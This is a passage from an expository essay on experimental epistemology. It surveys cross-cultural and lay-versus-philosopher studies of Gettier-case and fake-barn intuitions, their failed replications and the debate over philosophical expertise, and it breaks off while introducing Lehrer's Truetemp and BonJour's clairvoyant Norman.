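Two other stories mentioned a way the character could have been mistaken and added that he was not. In one of them, an animal in a zoo could have been a mule disguised as a zebra, but was a zebra. Western and East Asian students answered these stories similarly. Among Western students, 89% said the character did not know in one story and 69% said so in the other, compared with 70% and 50% of South Asian students. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich also reported differences between social classes, but philosophers paid much more attention to the results about culture.

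*Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* uses these results to argue against any epistemology that takes intuitions as its evidence. An epistemologist who starts from the Western verdict on Bob will reject the justified-true-belief theory, while one who uses the same method but starts from the majority verdict of the East Asian students will find nothing in the story that counts against it. Neither has a reason to prefer their own starting point, unless having grown up with it counts as one. As *Cross-Cultural Universality of Knowledge Attribution* summarizes it, the paper concludes that philosophers should not trust intuitions as evidence about the nature of knowledge, because intuitions depend on arbitrary factors such as ethnicity.

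Stich (2011), in *Do Different Groups Have Different Epistemic Intuitions?*, later argued that if one group has the intuition that Bob knows and another has the intuition that he does not, they cannot both be right. He added that a few such disagreements would do little harm, but that finding them in many of the cases epistemologists rely on would be a threat. Frank Jackson would deny that the groups disagree, because he thinks people who understand a Gettier story equally well and still give different answers mean different things by "know".

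The evidence for all this was thin. *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues 2015) reports 23 East Asian and 23 South Asian students, though Nagel counts 24 South Asians, so the two Asian majorities were about 13 and 14 people. If 23 people each tossed a coin, at least 13 would get heads about one time in three. The gap between the Asian and Western answers was statistically significant, which gave some reason to think that the groups differed but little reason to think that most East Asians would say that Bob knows.

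### Reading the story differently

Ernest Sosa objected in 2009 that the groups may not have been answering the same question. Readers fill in what a text leaves out, as the dispute about the logic of Gettier's argument showed. Students with different assumptions may have filled in the story differently, and so given different verdicts because they were picturing different situations.

The wording of Jill's story lends some support to this objection. "Drives an American car" can describe the car Jill has at the moment, in which case Bob is right by luck. It can also describe a habit, as in "drives to work". Jill was in the habit of driving American cars before the theft and kept the habit afterwards, and Bob has years of evidence for it. A reader who takes the phrase this way can answer "Really Knows" and still agree with Gettier, because Bob is then hardly lucky. Nagel adds that the story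 is easier for readers who know without thinking about it that a Buick is an American car.

Stich accepts that explanations like these may be correct, but replies that no single experiment can exclude them all and that researchers have to test them one at a time with new wordings and controls. John Turri ran a test of this kind in 2013. He presented the 2001 Gettier story in stages to 27 Indian participants recruited online, and 85% of them denied that the character knew. The sample was again small and perhaps unrepresentative, but the result suggests that some of the South Asian students in 2001 had lost track of the story.

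### Nagel and Stich on mindreading

Nagel also had a more general reason to expect agreement. She thinks readers decide whether Bob knows in the same way they decide whether a colleague knows about a meeting. They use what psychologists call mindreading, the everyday capacity to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to other people. People use it to predict what others will do and say, and they have years of practice in correcting the predictions that fail. It develops in much the same way in children from very different cultures, and psychologists find no difference in it between men and women. Weinberg had exempted mindreading from his attack on intuitions. Nagel argued that if verdicts on Gettier cases come from mindreading, they should be about as reliable and as widely shared as the other judgments it produces.

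Stich replied that psychologists have found only that people in every culture attribute knowledge, while Nagel's argument requires that they all attribute it in the same way. People in every culture have a language, for example, but their intuitions about which sentences are grammatical differ. People in every culture can also compare the lengths of two lines, but when Marshall Segall and colleagues tested 16 cultures in the 1960s, the Müller-Lyer illusion had no effect on San foragers of the Kalahari and a very strong effect on Americans.

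The studies of children do not show this. Tara Callaghan and colleagues found in 2005 that children in Canada, India, Peru, Samoa and Thailand all come to understand, between the ages of three and five, that a person can act on a false belief. But they described this as a common starting point that each culture develops in its own way. Ian Apperly, the psychologist from whom Nagel took the word "mindreading", thinks that humans share a simple system for tracking what others know, and that chimpanzees may have it too. A low-ranking chimpanzee, for example, is more willing to go after hidden food if its dominant rival did not see where the food went. But Apperly doubts that this system attributes knowledge in the adult sense, and Stich points out that it is much too limited to deal with anything like a Gettier case.

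Stich seems to be right about this. A shared starting point in childhood makes adults more likely to agree about Bob but does not guarantee that they will, so we have to return to the experiments to find out whether they do.

Nagel ran her own experiment with Valerie San Juan and Raymond Mar. They gave stories to 222 undergraduates, of whom 71 described themselves as White, 58 as South Asian and 28 as East Asian. Each story came in four versions, and each student read only one version of any story. In one story, a woman called Wanda looks at a station clock that shows 4:15. Depending on the version, the clock is working normally; is working but has no second hand, so Wanda could not have told if it had stopped; has been stuck at 4:15 for two days and is right by coincidence, which makes the story a Gettier case; or is stuck and wrong.

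| Version of the story | Participants who said that the character knew |
|---|---|
| Ordinary knowledge | 72.0% |
| True belief, with a possible error mentioned | 39.8% |
| Gettier case | 32.9% |
| Justified false belief | 15.8% |

Across the eight Gettier cases, students' answers had almost no correlation with their ethnic group (0.018, where 0 means no correlation) or their gender.

The students also read the story of Jill's car, word for word as in 2001, and 40% of the South Asian students said that Bob knew, compared with 14% of the White students. Nagel attributed the difference to something like a lack of interest in that story, since the groups had not differed on the other eight. Stich saw it as an apparent replication of the 2001 result, and complained that Nagel looked for innocent explanations only when the data went against her. She had no evidence that the South Asian students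 were less interested.

The gap is about 23 of 58 students against 10 of 71, which is too large to dismiss as chance. But if the two groups had different ideas of knowledge, the difference should also have appeared in Wanda's story and the others. More probably, something in Jill's story, perhaps the American cars or the word "drives", led the South Asian students to read it differently. This explanation is tentative because each student judged just two of the eight Gettier cases and some of the ethnic groups were small.

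### The failed replications

Other researchers then repeated the 2001 experiment and did not find the differences. Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan tested 140 participants, about three times as many as the two Asian groups of 2001 together, and reported their result in *No cross-cultural differences in the Gettier car case intuition* (2015). Hamid Seyedsayamdost also failed to replicate the cultural difference that year. According to Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, Seyedsayamdost also overturned the 2001 results about the zebra and about a story in which a conspiracy might be hiding the truth about cancer. *Cross-Cultural Universality of Knowledge Attribution* counts Nagel's experiment as a third failure to replicate, which is true of her eight new Gettier cases but not of Jill's car.

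These participants all read the stories in English, however, and nearly all the people in the earlier studies lived in the United States, Canada or Britain. An Indian student at an American university may well have learned to use the word "know" as Americans do. Agreement among such students is therefore weak evidence of how people judge the stories in Bengali or Japanese.

### Four countries and four languages

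Edouard Machery, Stich, David Rose and colleagues therefore tested people in their own countries and languages, using English in the United States, Portuguese in Brazil, Bengali in India and Japanese in Japan. The results could overturn Stich's own earlier finding.

Every participant read four stories, two of them Gettier cases. In the first, Paul Jones is worried because his wife Mary has not come home. He telephones a hospital and learns that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. She is another woman of the same name, but Paul's wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital. So he is right that his wife is in hospital, but only by luck. In the second, Luke's colleague Victor pretends to have been on holiday in Las Vegas and shows him faked photographs, while another colleague, Monica, has secretly been there. The other two stories were controls. In one, a clear case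 of knowledge, a man looks at a red table in good light. In the other, a clear case of false belief, a woman tries on a fake diamond that she thinks is real.

After each story, the participants answered two questions. In one, they said whether the character knew. In the other, they chose between "knew" and "felt like he or she knew but did not actually know". Machery and colleagues included the second question because people sometimes use "know" to describe how things seem from someone else's point of view. For example, a person may say that a gambler just *knew* his horse would win, even though it lost.

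On the second question, the four countries did not differ significantly in either Gettier case. Between 65% and 95% of participants, depending on the country and the story, said that the character did not actually know. On the plain question, only about a third of the Bengali speakers in India denied knowledge in the Gettier cases, compared with most people in the other three countries. Machery and colleagues suspect that this is because the Bengali verb *jáná*, the usual translation of "know", does not always distinguish knowing from believing.

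The second question might push people towards denying knowledge, since it offers them a description of somebody who is fooled, but the control with the red table counts against this. Participants in every country were much less likely to choose that description for a man who clearly knew the table's colour. Even on the plain question, fewer than 2.5% of the Bengali speakers denied that he knew, so the third of them who denied knowledge in the Gettier cases were responding to something in those stories.

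Machery and colleagues proposed that the Gettier intuition, the impression that the person in a Gettier case does not know, may reflect an innate "core folk epistemology" shared by all humans. On this hypothesis, every culture has a concept of knowledge that requires more than justified true belief, but these concepts could still differ. One culture might judge that Luke knows and Paul does not, while another might judge the reverse.

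They acknowledged that four countries are few and that most participants were undergraduates, so people without much formal education could judge differently. Because a story is a Gettier case only for someone who thinks the belief is justified, they also excluded everyone who thought it wasn't. This and other exclusions reduced the sample from 521 to 245, with only 37 Brazilian and 40 Indian participants. When they put back those who had found the belief unjustified, which raised the number to 409, the pattern was much the same.

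### Twenty-four sites

Two years later, a larger team used the story of Paul and Mary Jones again. For *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, Machery, Stich and colleagues collected answers in 17 languages from 2,838 people at 24 sites in 23 countries (counting Hong Kong as one), and analysed 2,230 after similar exclusions. Many participants were not students, and those in Colombia were Nasa people, who live in a non-industrial society. The team conceded that the earlier claim about a core epistemology might have been premature, because the four countries in the first study were all large industrial societies with market economies.

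At 23 of the 24 sites, roughly 70% to 90% of participants, including three quarters of the Nasa, said that Paul thought he knew that his wife was in hospital but did not actually know it. The exception was a group of Bedouins in Israel, but only 21 of them took part, and the researchers advise caution until more Bedouins have been tested.

The plain question again gave more mixed results. Most participants in Britain, Brazil, Portugal, the United States, China and South Korea said that Paul did not know. Most in France, Italy, Iran and Lebanon said that he did, as did most of the Bedouins. At many of the other sites opinion was close to evenly divided. Machery and colleagues saw no geographical or linguistic pattern, and concluded that people often use "know" and its translations more loosely than philosophers do. The division also differs from the one that *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*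 reported in 2001. Most Chinese and Korean participants gave the verdict that the paper had associated with the West, and most French and Italian participants gave the other.

The sample was also large enough to look for differences across all the participants. Men and women answered alike, which counts against an earlier suggestion by Wesley Buckwalter and Stich that their intuitions differ. Older people were slightly less likely to deny that Paul knew, as were people who scored high on conscientiousness, a measure of self-discipline and reliability. If 80% of the least conscientious people denied it, about 60% of the most conscientious would. Nobody has a good explanation for these differences, and it is hard to see why older or more conscientious people should be better at recognising knowledge.

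The participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. The odds of denying that Paul knew were two to three times higher among people who solved all three than among people who solved none. Machery and colleagues think that people who say Paul knows are misled by his resemblance to someone who does know, and would correct themselves if they thought harder. They compare this to the sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell", which sounds ungrammatical until one sees that somebody raced the horse past the barn. The result supports philosophers who had dismissed surveys because they collect hasty answers. But earlier experiments, including one that Machery co-authored, had found no effect of reflection on such verdicts, and he and his colleagues could not explain the conflict.

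These findings all come from one story. They are good evidence that people nearly everywhere can tell Paul's state of mind from knowledge when the question draws their attention to the difference, but weaker evidence that people would agree about other Gettier cases.

*Cross-Cultural Universality of Knowledge Attribution* tests whether odder patterns that philosophers and psychologists had found among English speakers also appear in other cultures. English speakers are more ready to say that somebody knows an animal is a zebra from looking at it than that somebody knows a lottery ticket will lose, however small its chance of winning. The same was true of 210 Koreans and 78 Taiwanese. English speakers also attribute knowledge more readily when the outcome is harmful. In one story used to test this, Sam pumps water after hearing that it may contain a chemical. A fungus in his pump, not the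 chemical, then kills the crops or, in another version, makes them thrive. Across three such stories, when the outcome was bad, 753 Koreans were more willing to say that the character knew what would happen. The 840 Chinese participants showed the effect clearly in only one story and not at all in another. The paper's introduction describes the Chinese and Korean results as entirely consistent with the original ones, which is true of the Koreans but too strong for the Chinese.

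### How much agreement there is

Joshua Knobe, one of the founders of experimental philosophy, reviewed these and many other results in 2021. He concluded that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across groups such as cultures, genders and ages, and across the situations in which people answer. He said he had expected the opposite and had no explanation for the stability.

Knobe claims that where people disagree, they disagree in similar proportions everywhere. In a large survey by Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues, 47% of people said somebody could have free will in a universe where earlier events determine everything that happens, and 53% said nobody could. The split did not differ significantly between regions of the world. Knobe infers that such questions confuse people because of something basic in human psychology, rather than because of how any one culture has taught them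 to think. He also accepts that some differences between cultures are real, including one in responses to a kind of story about moral responsibility.

Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, strongly disagreed with an earlier, shorter version of this argument, which Knobe had published in 2019, citing 30 studies with 12,696 participants. They accused him of cherry-picking and listed 100 studies, with more than 40 million participants in all, that report differences between groups. They acknowledged that this total is misleading, since nearly all of the 40 million took part in a single experiment on moral dilemmas. Without the three largest studies, the total is about 93,000.

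Few of these studies bear on Jill's car. Most concern morality, free will, reference or whether somebody acted intentionally, and some compare people who differ in personality or religion. By the list's labels, 12 of the 100 concern epistemic intuitions. Four of those compare philosophers with other people, two compare speakers of different native languages, and one is the study at 24 sites, which is listed for its findings about personality, age and reflection. The other five concern culture, and one of them is Kim and Yuan's failed replication, which Stich and Machery include because of a footnote.

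The other four all concern stories that mention a possible error. John Waterman and colleagues contributed three of them, and found Indians *less* willing than Americans and Chinese to attribute knowledge when a story raised such a possibility. In 2001 the South Asian students had been more willing than the Western ones. Krzysztof Sękowski, Adrian Ziółkowski and Maciej Tarnowski tested the zebra story on 415 participants, and their title, *Western Skeptic vs Indian Realist*, suggests that they found a difference in the same direction as in 2001. Cultures may therefore differ in how seriously they take remote possibilities of error, but the direction of the difference varies between studies.

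Stich and Machery concede that several of the 2001 results failed to replicate, but add that this may give a distorted impression. The failures all concern two provocative papers that people wanted to check, whereas nobody had tried to replicate the studies that Knobe cited for agreement across cultures and among children. This is a reasonable warning about intuitions in general, but it has less force for Gettier cases, because Machery and Stich themselves extended the test of the Paul and Mary Jones story from four countries to 23 and the verdict stayed the same. The differences about knowledge that they found most striking were between philosophers and everybody else, rather than between cultures.

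## Darrel and the lookalike animals: when philosophers and other people disagree

Darrel is an ecologist surveying red speckled ground squirrels in a national park. Through his binoculars he sees a small, bushy-tailed animal with red markings on its chest and belly. No other native species has these markings, so he writes in his journal that there is at least one red speckled ground squirrel in Zone 3 that day. Unknown to him, prairie dogs with the same markings have recently invaded the park, and the squirrels have not driven them all out of Zone 3. The animal Darrel is looking at is a squirrel, but he could easily have been looking at a prairie dog and made the same note.

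The story is modelled on one that the philosopher Alvin Goldman published in 1976, in which a man called Henry points out a barn without realising that it is the only real one among papier-mâché fakes. Many philosophers hold that Henry does not know he is looking at a barn, and according to a standard encyclopedia entry from 2014, epistemologists broadly agreed on this.

Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw (2015), in *Knowledge and Luck*, tested whether people without philosophical training judge such cases the same way. They recruited 135 Americans online and gave each one version of Darrel's story. Some read the version with the lookalikes. Others read an ordinary version, in which some underground water is drying up but there are no prairie dogs. The rest read a version in which the animal Darrel sees is a prairie dog. Participants then chose whether Darrel "knows" or "only believes" that there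 is a squirrel in Zone 3.

In the ordinary version, 81% of participants said that Darrel knows, compared with 67% in the version with the lookalikes, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 16% said so when he was looking at a prairie dog. Large majorities thought his belief reasonable in every version. Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw concluded that an unrealized threat of error does not significantly affect whether people regard a belief as knowledge.

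With about 45 readers for each version, the difference is about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real but modest effect. Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues had already reported such an effect in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments* (2014). Their participants attributed knowledge less readily in a fake-barn case than in an ordinary one, though they still attributed it. Increasing the number of fakes made no difference, which is odd if people were responding to how easily the man could have been wrong.

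### Running the experiment again

*Registered Replication Report* (Hall, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger experiment, which used Darrel's story and two others in which somebody identifies a real thing among lookalikes. It had 4,724 participants in 19 regions of the world. As in any registered replication, the researchers committed themselves to their methods and analysis before they collected the data. Participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in the ordinary cases than in the Gettier-type ones. The difference was smallest for Darrel's story, where it was about the same size as in 2015.

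The figure of 1.86 is an odds ratio, which makes the difference sound larger than it is. About 57% of participants attributed knowledge in the ordinary cases, or odds of about 1.3 to 1. Dividing those odds by 1.86 gives about 0.7 to 1, so roughly 41% would have attributed knowledge in the Gettier-type cases. Just as strikingly, about 43% denied knowledge in the ordinary cases, where people had it by philosophers' standards.

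Wesley Buckwalter, one of Darrel's inventors, and the psychologist Ori Friedman argued in a published comment that the replication's results were "basically the same" as those of 2015, and that the replicators should have counted it a success. Twelve of the replicators answered that the original result had been inconclusive. The original odds ratio was 2.00, but its margin of error ran from 0.77 to 5.21, so the true difference could have been large, zero, or in the opposite direction. In the replication, the margin ran from 1.78 to 1.94.

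Buckwalter and Friedman are right that the two estimates agree. But in 2015 Buckwalter and his colleagues inferred from finding no significant difference that people are insensitive to this kind of luck, and the larger sample shows that this inference was a mistake. The replicators wrote that Gettier intuitions "were by no means common" among their participants and that the theoretical importance of so small an effect is debatable. They also asked whether the characters were lucky, and the answers did not alter the size of the effect. This is a problem for the view that Darrel's luck is why people deny that he has knowledge.

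Buckwalter and Friedman also wanted researchers to study particular forms of luck instead of Gettier cases in general. The replicators thought researchers should establish that there was an effect before looking for mechanisms to explain it. Buckwalter and Friedman had the better argument here, because a decade of experiments had already shown that people treat some Gettier cases very differently from others.

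### Katie's pen and Corey's coin

The dispute over lay verdicts began in earnest in 2012, when Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman published a series of experiments in which most participants attributed knowledge in Gettier cases. In one story, Katie leaves her blue Bic pen on the coffee table, and two burglars break in while she is in the shower. One takes her pen, and the other absent-mindedly leaves his own identical pen in its place. Katie still believes that there is a pen on the table, and she is right, but only because of the second burglar. 69% of participants said that she really knows there is a pen there.

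Starmans and Friedman also found cases in which people refused to attribute knowledge to someone with a justified true belief, so they did not conclude that ordinary people equate the two. Turri (2017), in *Experimental Epistemology and “Gettier” Cases*, retells a pair of their stories about Corey, who collects coins in a piggy bank. Corey reads the date 1936 on a quarter, puts it in the bank and takes a nap. While he sleeps, his roommate removes the coin. The bank contains another 1936 quarter, which Corey has never noticed, so his belief that there is one in the bank is still true. In one version he read the date correctly, and in the other the coin was from 1938 but part of the date had rubbed off.

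When Corey read the date correctly, he had what Starmans and Friedman call authentic evidence. His belief was true when he formed it, and his evidence came from the thing that made it true. With the worn coin he had apparent evidence, which only seems informative about reality. Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey report in *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities* that 67% of Starmans and Friedman's participants attributed knowledge in a case with authentic evidence, compared with 30% in a case with apparent evidence.

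Jennifer Nagel, Valerie San Juan and Raymond Mar disputed this in 2013. Most participants in their experiment with Wanda's stopped clock denied that the characters in Gettier cases had knowledge, and the researchers argued that authentic evidence made no difference. Starmans and Friedman replied that this argument rested partly on a statistical miscalculation. Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw agreed about the miscalculation, and their own results also support the distinction.

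Their largest experiment, with 813 participants, used a story about Emma, who buys a stone from the diamond display in a department store, puts it in her pocket and walks out. Each participant read one version of the story and judged whether Emma knows, as she leaves, that there is a diamond in her pocket.

| What happens in the story | Participants who said that Emma knows |
|---|---|
| She buys a diamond and leaves | 90% |
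| She buys a diamond; a thief tries to steal it and fails | 83% |
| A thief steals her diamond; someone secretly slips a diamond into her pocket | 55% |
| A thief steals her diamond; long ago her grandmother secretly sewed another into the pocket | 39% |
| Her stone is a fake, which a thief steals; someone secretly slips a diamond into her pocket | 38% |
| Her stone is a fake, which a thief steals; her grandmother's diamond is in the pocket | 19% |
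| Her stone is a fake, and nothing else happens | 12% |

By some philosophers' definitions, every version except the top and bottom ones is a Gettier case. In these five, the proportion of people who attributed knowledge ranged from 19% to 83%. People attributed knowledge more often when Emma had bought a real diamond than when she had bought a fake, and more often when the replacement was like the stone she had in mind than when it had been in the lining for years. *Knowledge and Luck* calls "Gettier case" a theoretically useless category because it is almost no help in predicting what people will say.

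This helps explain why surveys seemed to contradict each other, but it does less damage to Gettier's argument than it may seem to. Gonnerman and colleagues ask why a philosopher should use the unfavourable verdicts to attack the justified-true-belief theory rather than use the favourable ones to defend it. One counterexample is enough to refute the theory. A defender who points to the 69% who say that Katie knows still has to explain why only 19% agree that Emma knows when her stone is a fake and her grandmother's diamond is in the pocket. Gettier's own Smith resembles Emma with the fake, because his evidence was that Jones would get the job, and Jones was never going to get it. Lay people and philosophers therefore disagree less about whether knowledge is justified true belief than about Katie, Henry and Darrel, who saw the real thing.

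It is unclear whether the difference between the two kinds of evidence holds everywhere. Gonnerman and colleagues ran three experiments with Americans and Indians. In one, the difference appeared in both groups; in another, it appeared only among Americans; and in the remaining one, it was stronger among Indians.

### Helping readers to follow the story

Another possibility is that lay people attribute knowledge to Katie because they miss something that philosophers notice. In *A Conspicuous Art* (2013), Turri argued that a Gettier case has three stages. Someone has a well-justified belief, then bad luck occurs that would normally make it false, and then separate good luck makes it true anyway. He showed readers each stage on a separate screen and asked each time whether the belief was true.

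Robert displays his 1804 silver dollar over the fireplace in his library. He closes the library doors, greets his dinner guests and tells them that there is an 1804 silver dollar in the library. A thief has just stolen his coin, but another 1804 silver dollar is in the fireplace's mortar, where a carpenter dropped it while building the fireplace two centuries ago. In this version, 89% of readers said that Robert only thinks he knows that there is such a coin in the library. In the control version, his own coin has merely fallen onto the rug, and 84% said that he really knows.

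The control shows that people do not deny knowledge just because a story comes in three parts or contains an odd coincidence. However, Robert's story differs from Katie's in more than its layout. The coin sealed in the fireplace is nothing like the coin he had in mind, and the case of Emma's grandmother shows that this kind of difference makes people less willing to attribute knowledge. Turri did find in other experiments that breaking up a single story lowers the proportion of people who attribute knowledge, though he says it is unclear why. He also retested Katie's story, both as Starmans and Friedman had told it and with slight changes, and 56% of 79 participants said that she knows.

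The phrasing of the question matters too. People attribute knowledge in the story of Jill's car less often when they choose between "really knows" and "only believes" than when they choose between "knows" and "does not know". So the number of people who think that Katie knows may also depend on how they are asked.

Turri has also complained about how philosophers present such cases to each other. Gettier wrote that Smith chose his cities "quite at random", had "no idea" where Brown was and was right "by the sheerest coincidence", and then told his readers that Smith did not know. Psychologists would not trust the answers to a question worded that way. Turri added in his 2017 review that nobody had published a survey of what philosophers think of Gettier's own cases, so claims about what most of them believe were speculative.

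### Philosophers and other academics

For *Expert or Esoteric?* (2020), Starmans and Friedman collected judgements from 204 philosophers, 1,581 academics in other disciplines and 336 lay people. The other academics and the lay people attributed knowledge in some Gettier cases, and the philosophers did not. Between 65% and 69% of the lay people attributed it. Reminding participants that the character might be mistaken made the other academics and the lay people much less willing to attribute knowledge but did not affect the philosophers. Starmans and Friedman concluded that other academics share the lay concept of knowledge and that philosophers have a substantially different one.

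The other academics, including physicists and historians, did not side with the philosophers, though they should be more careful readers than lay people and more used to abstract argument. So those factors don't seem to explain why lay people say that Katie knows. Whatever separates philosophers from everyone else is more specific than education or intelligence.

*Is the philosopher's concept of knowledge an outlier?* (2020), a post on Brian Leiter's philosophy blog, Leiter Reports, called the result amusing but not wholly surprising, and asked what work philosophers would be doing if their concept merely matched the ordinary one. In *Not Esoteric, Just Fallible* (2020), Ho rejects the conclusion that philosophers have been indoctrinated into a special concept, and argues that the results show at most that philosophical reflection is fallible. On his view, philosophers and lay people can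 have the same concept in mind even if one group is mistaken about Katie.

### The argument from expertise

Many philosophers would say that the lay people are mistaken. Mathematicians do not test theorems by surveying the public, and physicists do not worry if the public misunderstands falling bodies. Similarly, Timothy Williamson has argued that philosophers learn to apply general concepts to particular examples "with careful attention to the relevant subtleties", and that this makes them better judges of Gettier cases.

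Kirk Ludwig compares the judgement that a thought experiment requires with a mathematical one. There are as many odd numbers as whole numbers, because the two can be paired off, 1 with 1, 2 with 3, 3 with 5 and in general *n* with 2*n* − 1, with none left over. Most people, when asked, answer at once that there are not as many, but anyone who follows the pairing sees that this is wrong. Ludwig thinks thought experiments also call for a considered judgement, in which the basis for the correct answer becomes clear.

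The comparison raises the question of how philosophers acquired their skill. Research on other professions suggests that experts outperform novices in fields where training gives direct feedback, such as chess, weather forecasting and livestock judging, and generally do not in fields where it doesn't, such as clinical psychiatry and long-term political forecasting. Unlike a weather forecaster, who learns the next day whether he was right about rain, a student who says that Henry knows learns only that his teacher disagrees. Several philosophers have taken this research as grounds for doubting philosophical expertise. Bach (2019), in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status...*, denies that the findings carry over to philosophy. Buckwalter (2016), in *Intuition Fail*, takes a middle position, pointing out that genuine experts in many fields have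 well-documented biases and limits, so catching philosophers in an error does not show that they lack expertise.

Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann preferred to test epistemologists directly. They reasoned that a defence of expertise needs evidence that experts' intuitions differ from lay ones, are better, and agree with the profession's official view. The epistemologists did well on some stories. For example, only 3.8% of them agreed that a little girl knew the outcome of a coin flip, compared with 33.8% of lay participants.

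But on stories modelled on the fake barns, the epistemologists tended to attribute knowledge, just as the lay people did. An unpublished study by Adam Carter, Duncan Pritchard and Joshua Shepherd found the same, although its experts were less inclined to attribute knowledge than its lay participants. For cases like Darrel's, then, philosophers' intuitions may differ less from the public's than from what philosophy reference works report. Philosophers could still be expert judges of such cases even if those works misreport their judgments.

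Results from ethics also give limited reassurance. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, by Horvath and Wiegmann, describes a later online study in which irrelevant features of a story swayed both moral philosophers and lay people, though in some cases the philosophers were swayed slightly less. Horvath and Wiegmann call the question of expertise in moral philosophy "anything but settled".

### Paying people to agree with philosophers

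If lay verdicts come from haste or inexperience, it should be possible to improve them. After psychologists found that people make elementary mistakes about probability, economists showed that people make fewer of them if they can earn money for a correct answer, practise beforehand or talk the problem over. One philosopher expected the same methods to lead lay people to the textbook view of Gettier cases, and tried them on 2,295 participants in Britain and the Netherlands.

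The story was another of Starmans and Friedman's. Peter leaves his black plastic watch on the coffee table, and while he showers, a burglar replaces it with an identical one. Without any incentive, 72% of the British participants said that Peter really knows that there is a watch on the table. Offering £5 for the correct answer did not lower that figure. Neither did four practice stories, each followed by the philosophers' answer, nor a course of about twenty minutes with ten stories, explanations in the style of an introductory class and the £5 bonus. In separate experiments, students who discussed the story in groups were no more likely than other students to give the philosophers' answer, that Peter doesn't know. Payment and practice still had no effect on students who answered in soundproofed cubicles without phones or internet.

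The discussions bear most directly on Ludwig's comparison. When one member of a group sees how to pair the whole numbers with the odd ones, he can show the others, and they will see it too. Many of the students already thought that Peter did not know, but talking with them did not persuade the rest.

A control version of the story gives reason for caution, however. In it, the burglar leaves a banknote instead of a watch, so Peter's belief is false. Yet 44% of the British participants said that he really knows there is a watch on the table, compared with 11% in the original American study, and payment did not reduce this either. Some of these people must have lost track of the story, or used "knows" to describe how sure Peter was. Their verdict on the identical watch is therefore weak evidence about the ordinary concept of knowledge, so it is unsurprising that a bonus for careful thought did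 not change it. The training may also have failed to address Peter's case. The practice stories included Jill's car, and a person could learn why Bob does not know about a car he has never seen without concluding anything about Peter, who put a watch on the table himself.

The experiment counts against the idea that lay people would agree with philosophers if they paid attention. It does not show who is right, because the answer treated as correct, which could earn participants £5, was the one in the textbooks.

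### Whether training improves an intuition or spoils it

Nagel says epistemologists are far from agreeing on whether some people's intuitions deserve more weight than others'. In 1998, Goldman and Joel Pust, who treat intuitions as evidence about the concepts in a thinker's own mind, raised the opposite worry to Williamson's. A philosopher's theory of knowledge may shape what strikes him as knowledge, and his verdict then gives the theory no independent support. They thought it better to consult people who have no theory to defend, as linguists do about grammar.

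Both worries fit the survey results equally well. Philosophers may be unmoved by a reminder that Katie might be wrong because they understand the case better, or because they learned the answer as undergraduates. Students who never shared the textbook verdict may also have been less likely to continue in philosophy.

Many epistemologists attributed knowledge in fake-barn cases, although they had presumably all read that Henry does not know. This is some evidence against the stronger form of the worry, since training evidently does not simply overwrite people's intuitions. But their disagreement with the textbook view of barns also makes it harder to dismiss lay people who disagree with it, and it leaves little support in either group for the claim that Darrel does not know.

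Whose verdict counts may depend on whether the verdict is meant to apply a concept or to revise it. *Concept Revision, Concept Application and the Role of Intuitions in Gettier Cases* (Sękowski 2022) illustrates the difference with football. Two spectators who argue about whether a goal has been scored accept the same rule and disagree about whether the whole ball crossed the line. Officials at FIFA, which sets the rules, may agree on where the ball was and argue about whether the rule should change. Similarly, a philosopher who denies that Smith has knowledge might be applying the shared concept of knowledge or proposing a better one.

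Sękowski thinks the intuitions of people immersed in philosophy can be good evidence for a proposal of this second sort, but he means intuitions about what knowledge should require in general, not about whether a particular person has it. Even on his view, an epistemologist's immediate reaction to Darrel carries no special authority. She can, however, recommend a stricter standard and give a reason for it, such as that a man who cannot tell squirrels from prairie dogs is a poor source of information about the squirrels in Zone 3.

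## Mr. Truetemp: a reliable belief that seems not to be knowledge

Goldman told the story of Henry and the fake barns in the 1976 paper that set out his reliabilist theory of knowledge. On that theory, a true belief is knowledge if and only if it comes from a reliable process. Henry would have made the same judgement about any of the fakes, so a reliabilist can explain why he does not know. Critics of the theory wanted a character whose way of forming beliefs hardly ever fails but who still seems not to know.

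In 1990, the philosopher Keith Lehrer described a reliable belief that seems not to be knowledge. A surgeon implants a device called a tempucomp in the head of a man named Mr. Truetemp, who has no idea that it is there. The device measures the temperature accurately and makes him think of it. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks a thermometer, because the device also makes him accept these thoughts without reflection. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer asks whether he knows this and answers, "Surely not."

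The argument works like Gettier's. Truetemp's belief is true, and Lehrer stipulates that the process behind it is reliable, so Goldman's theory implies that Truetemp knows the temperature. If he doesn't, then truth and reliability together are not enough for knowledge. Lehrer's explanation is that Truetemp does not know why the thought occurred to him or that such thoughts are almost always correct. (The objection that reliability is not even necessary, at least for justification, rests on a different story, about a thinker whom a demon deceives.)

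Laurence BonJour had told a similar story in 1980 about a man called Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his having it. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York City. The belief is true and comes from his clairvoyance, but he has no evidence for it.

BonJour completes the story in two ways. In the first, Norman believes he is clairvoyant, and would stop believing that the President is in New York if he stopped believing in his power. He has no grounds for thinking he is clairvoyant, so that belief is irrational, and BonJour holds that the belief about the President is irrational too because it depends on his belief in his power. In the second, Norman does not believe he is clairvoyant. As far as he can tell, he has no way of knowing where the President is. BonJour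 asks why Norman does not dismiss the belief as an unfounded hunch, and concludes that he is "epistemically irrational and irresponsible" to keep it.

Lehrer's verdict is about knowledge, while BonJour's is about justification and counts against a theory of knowledge only if knowledge requires justification. Goldman has to answer both because he explains knowledge and justification in terms of reliability.

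### Goldman's list of good and bad processes

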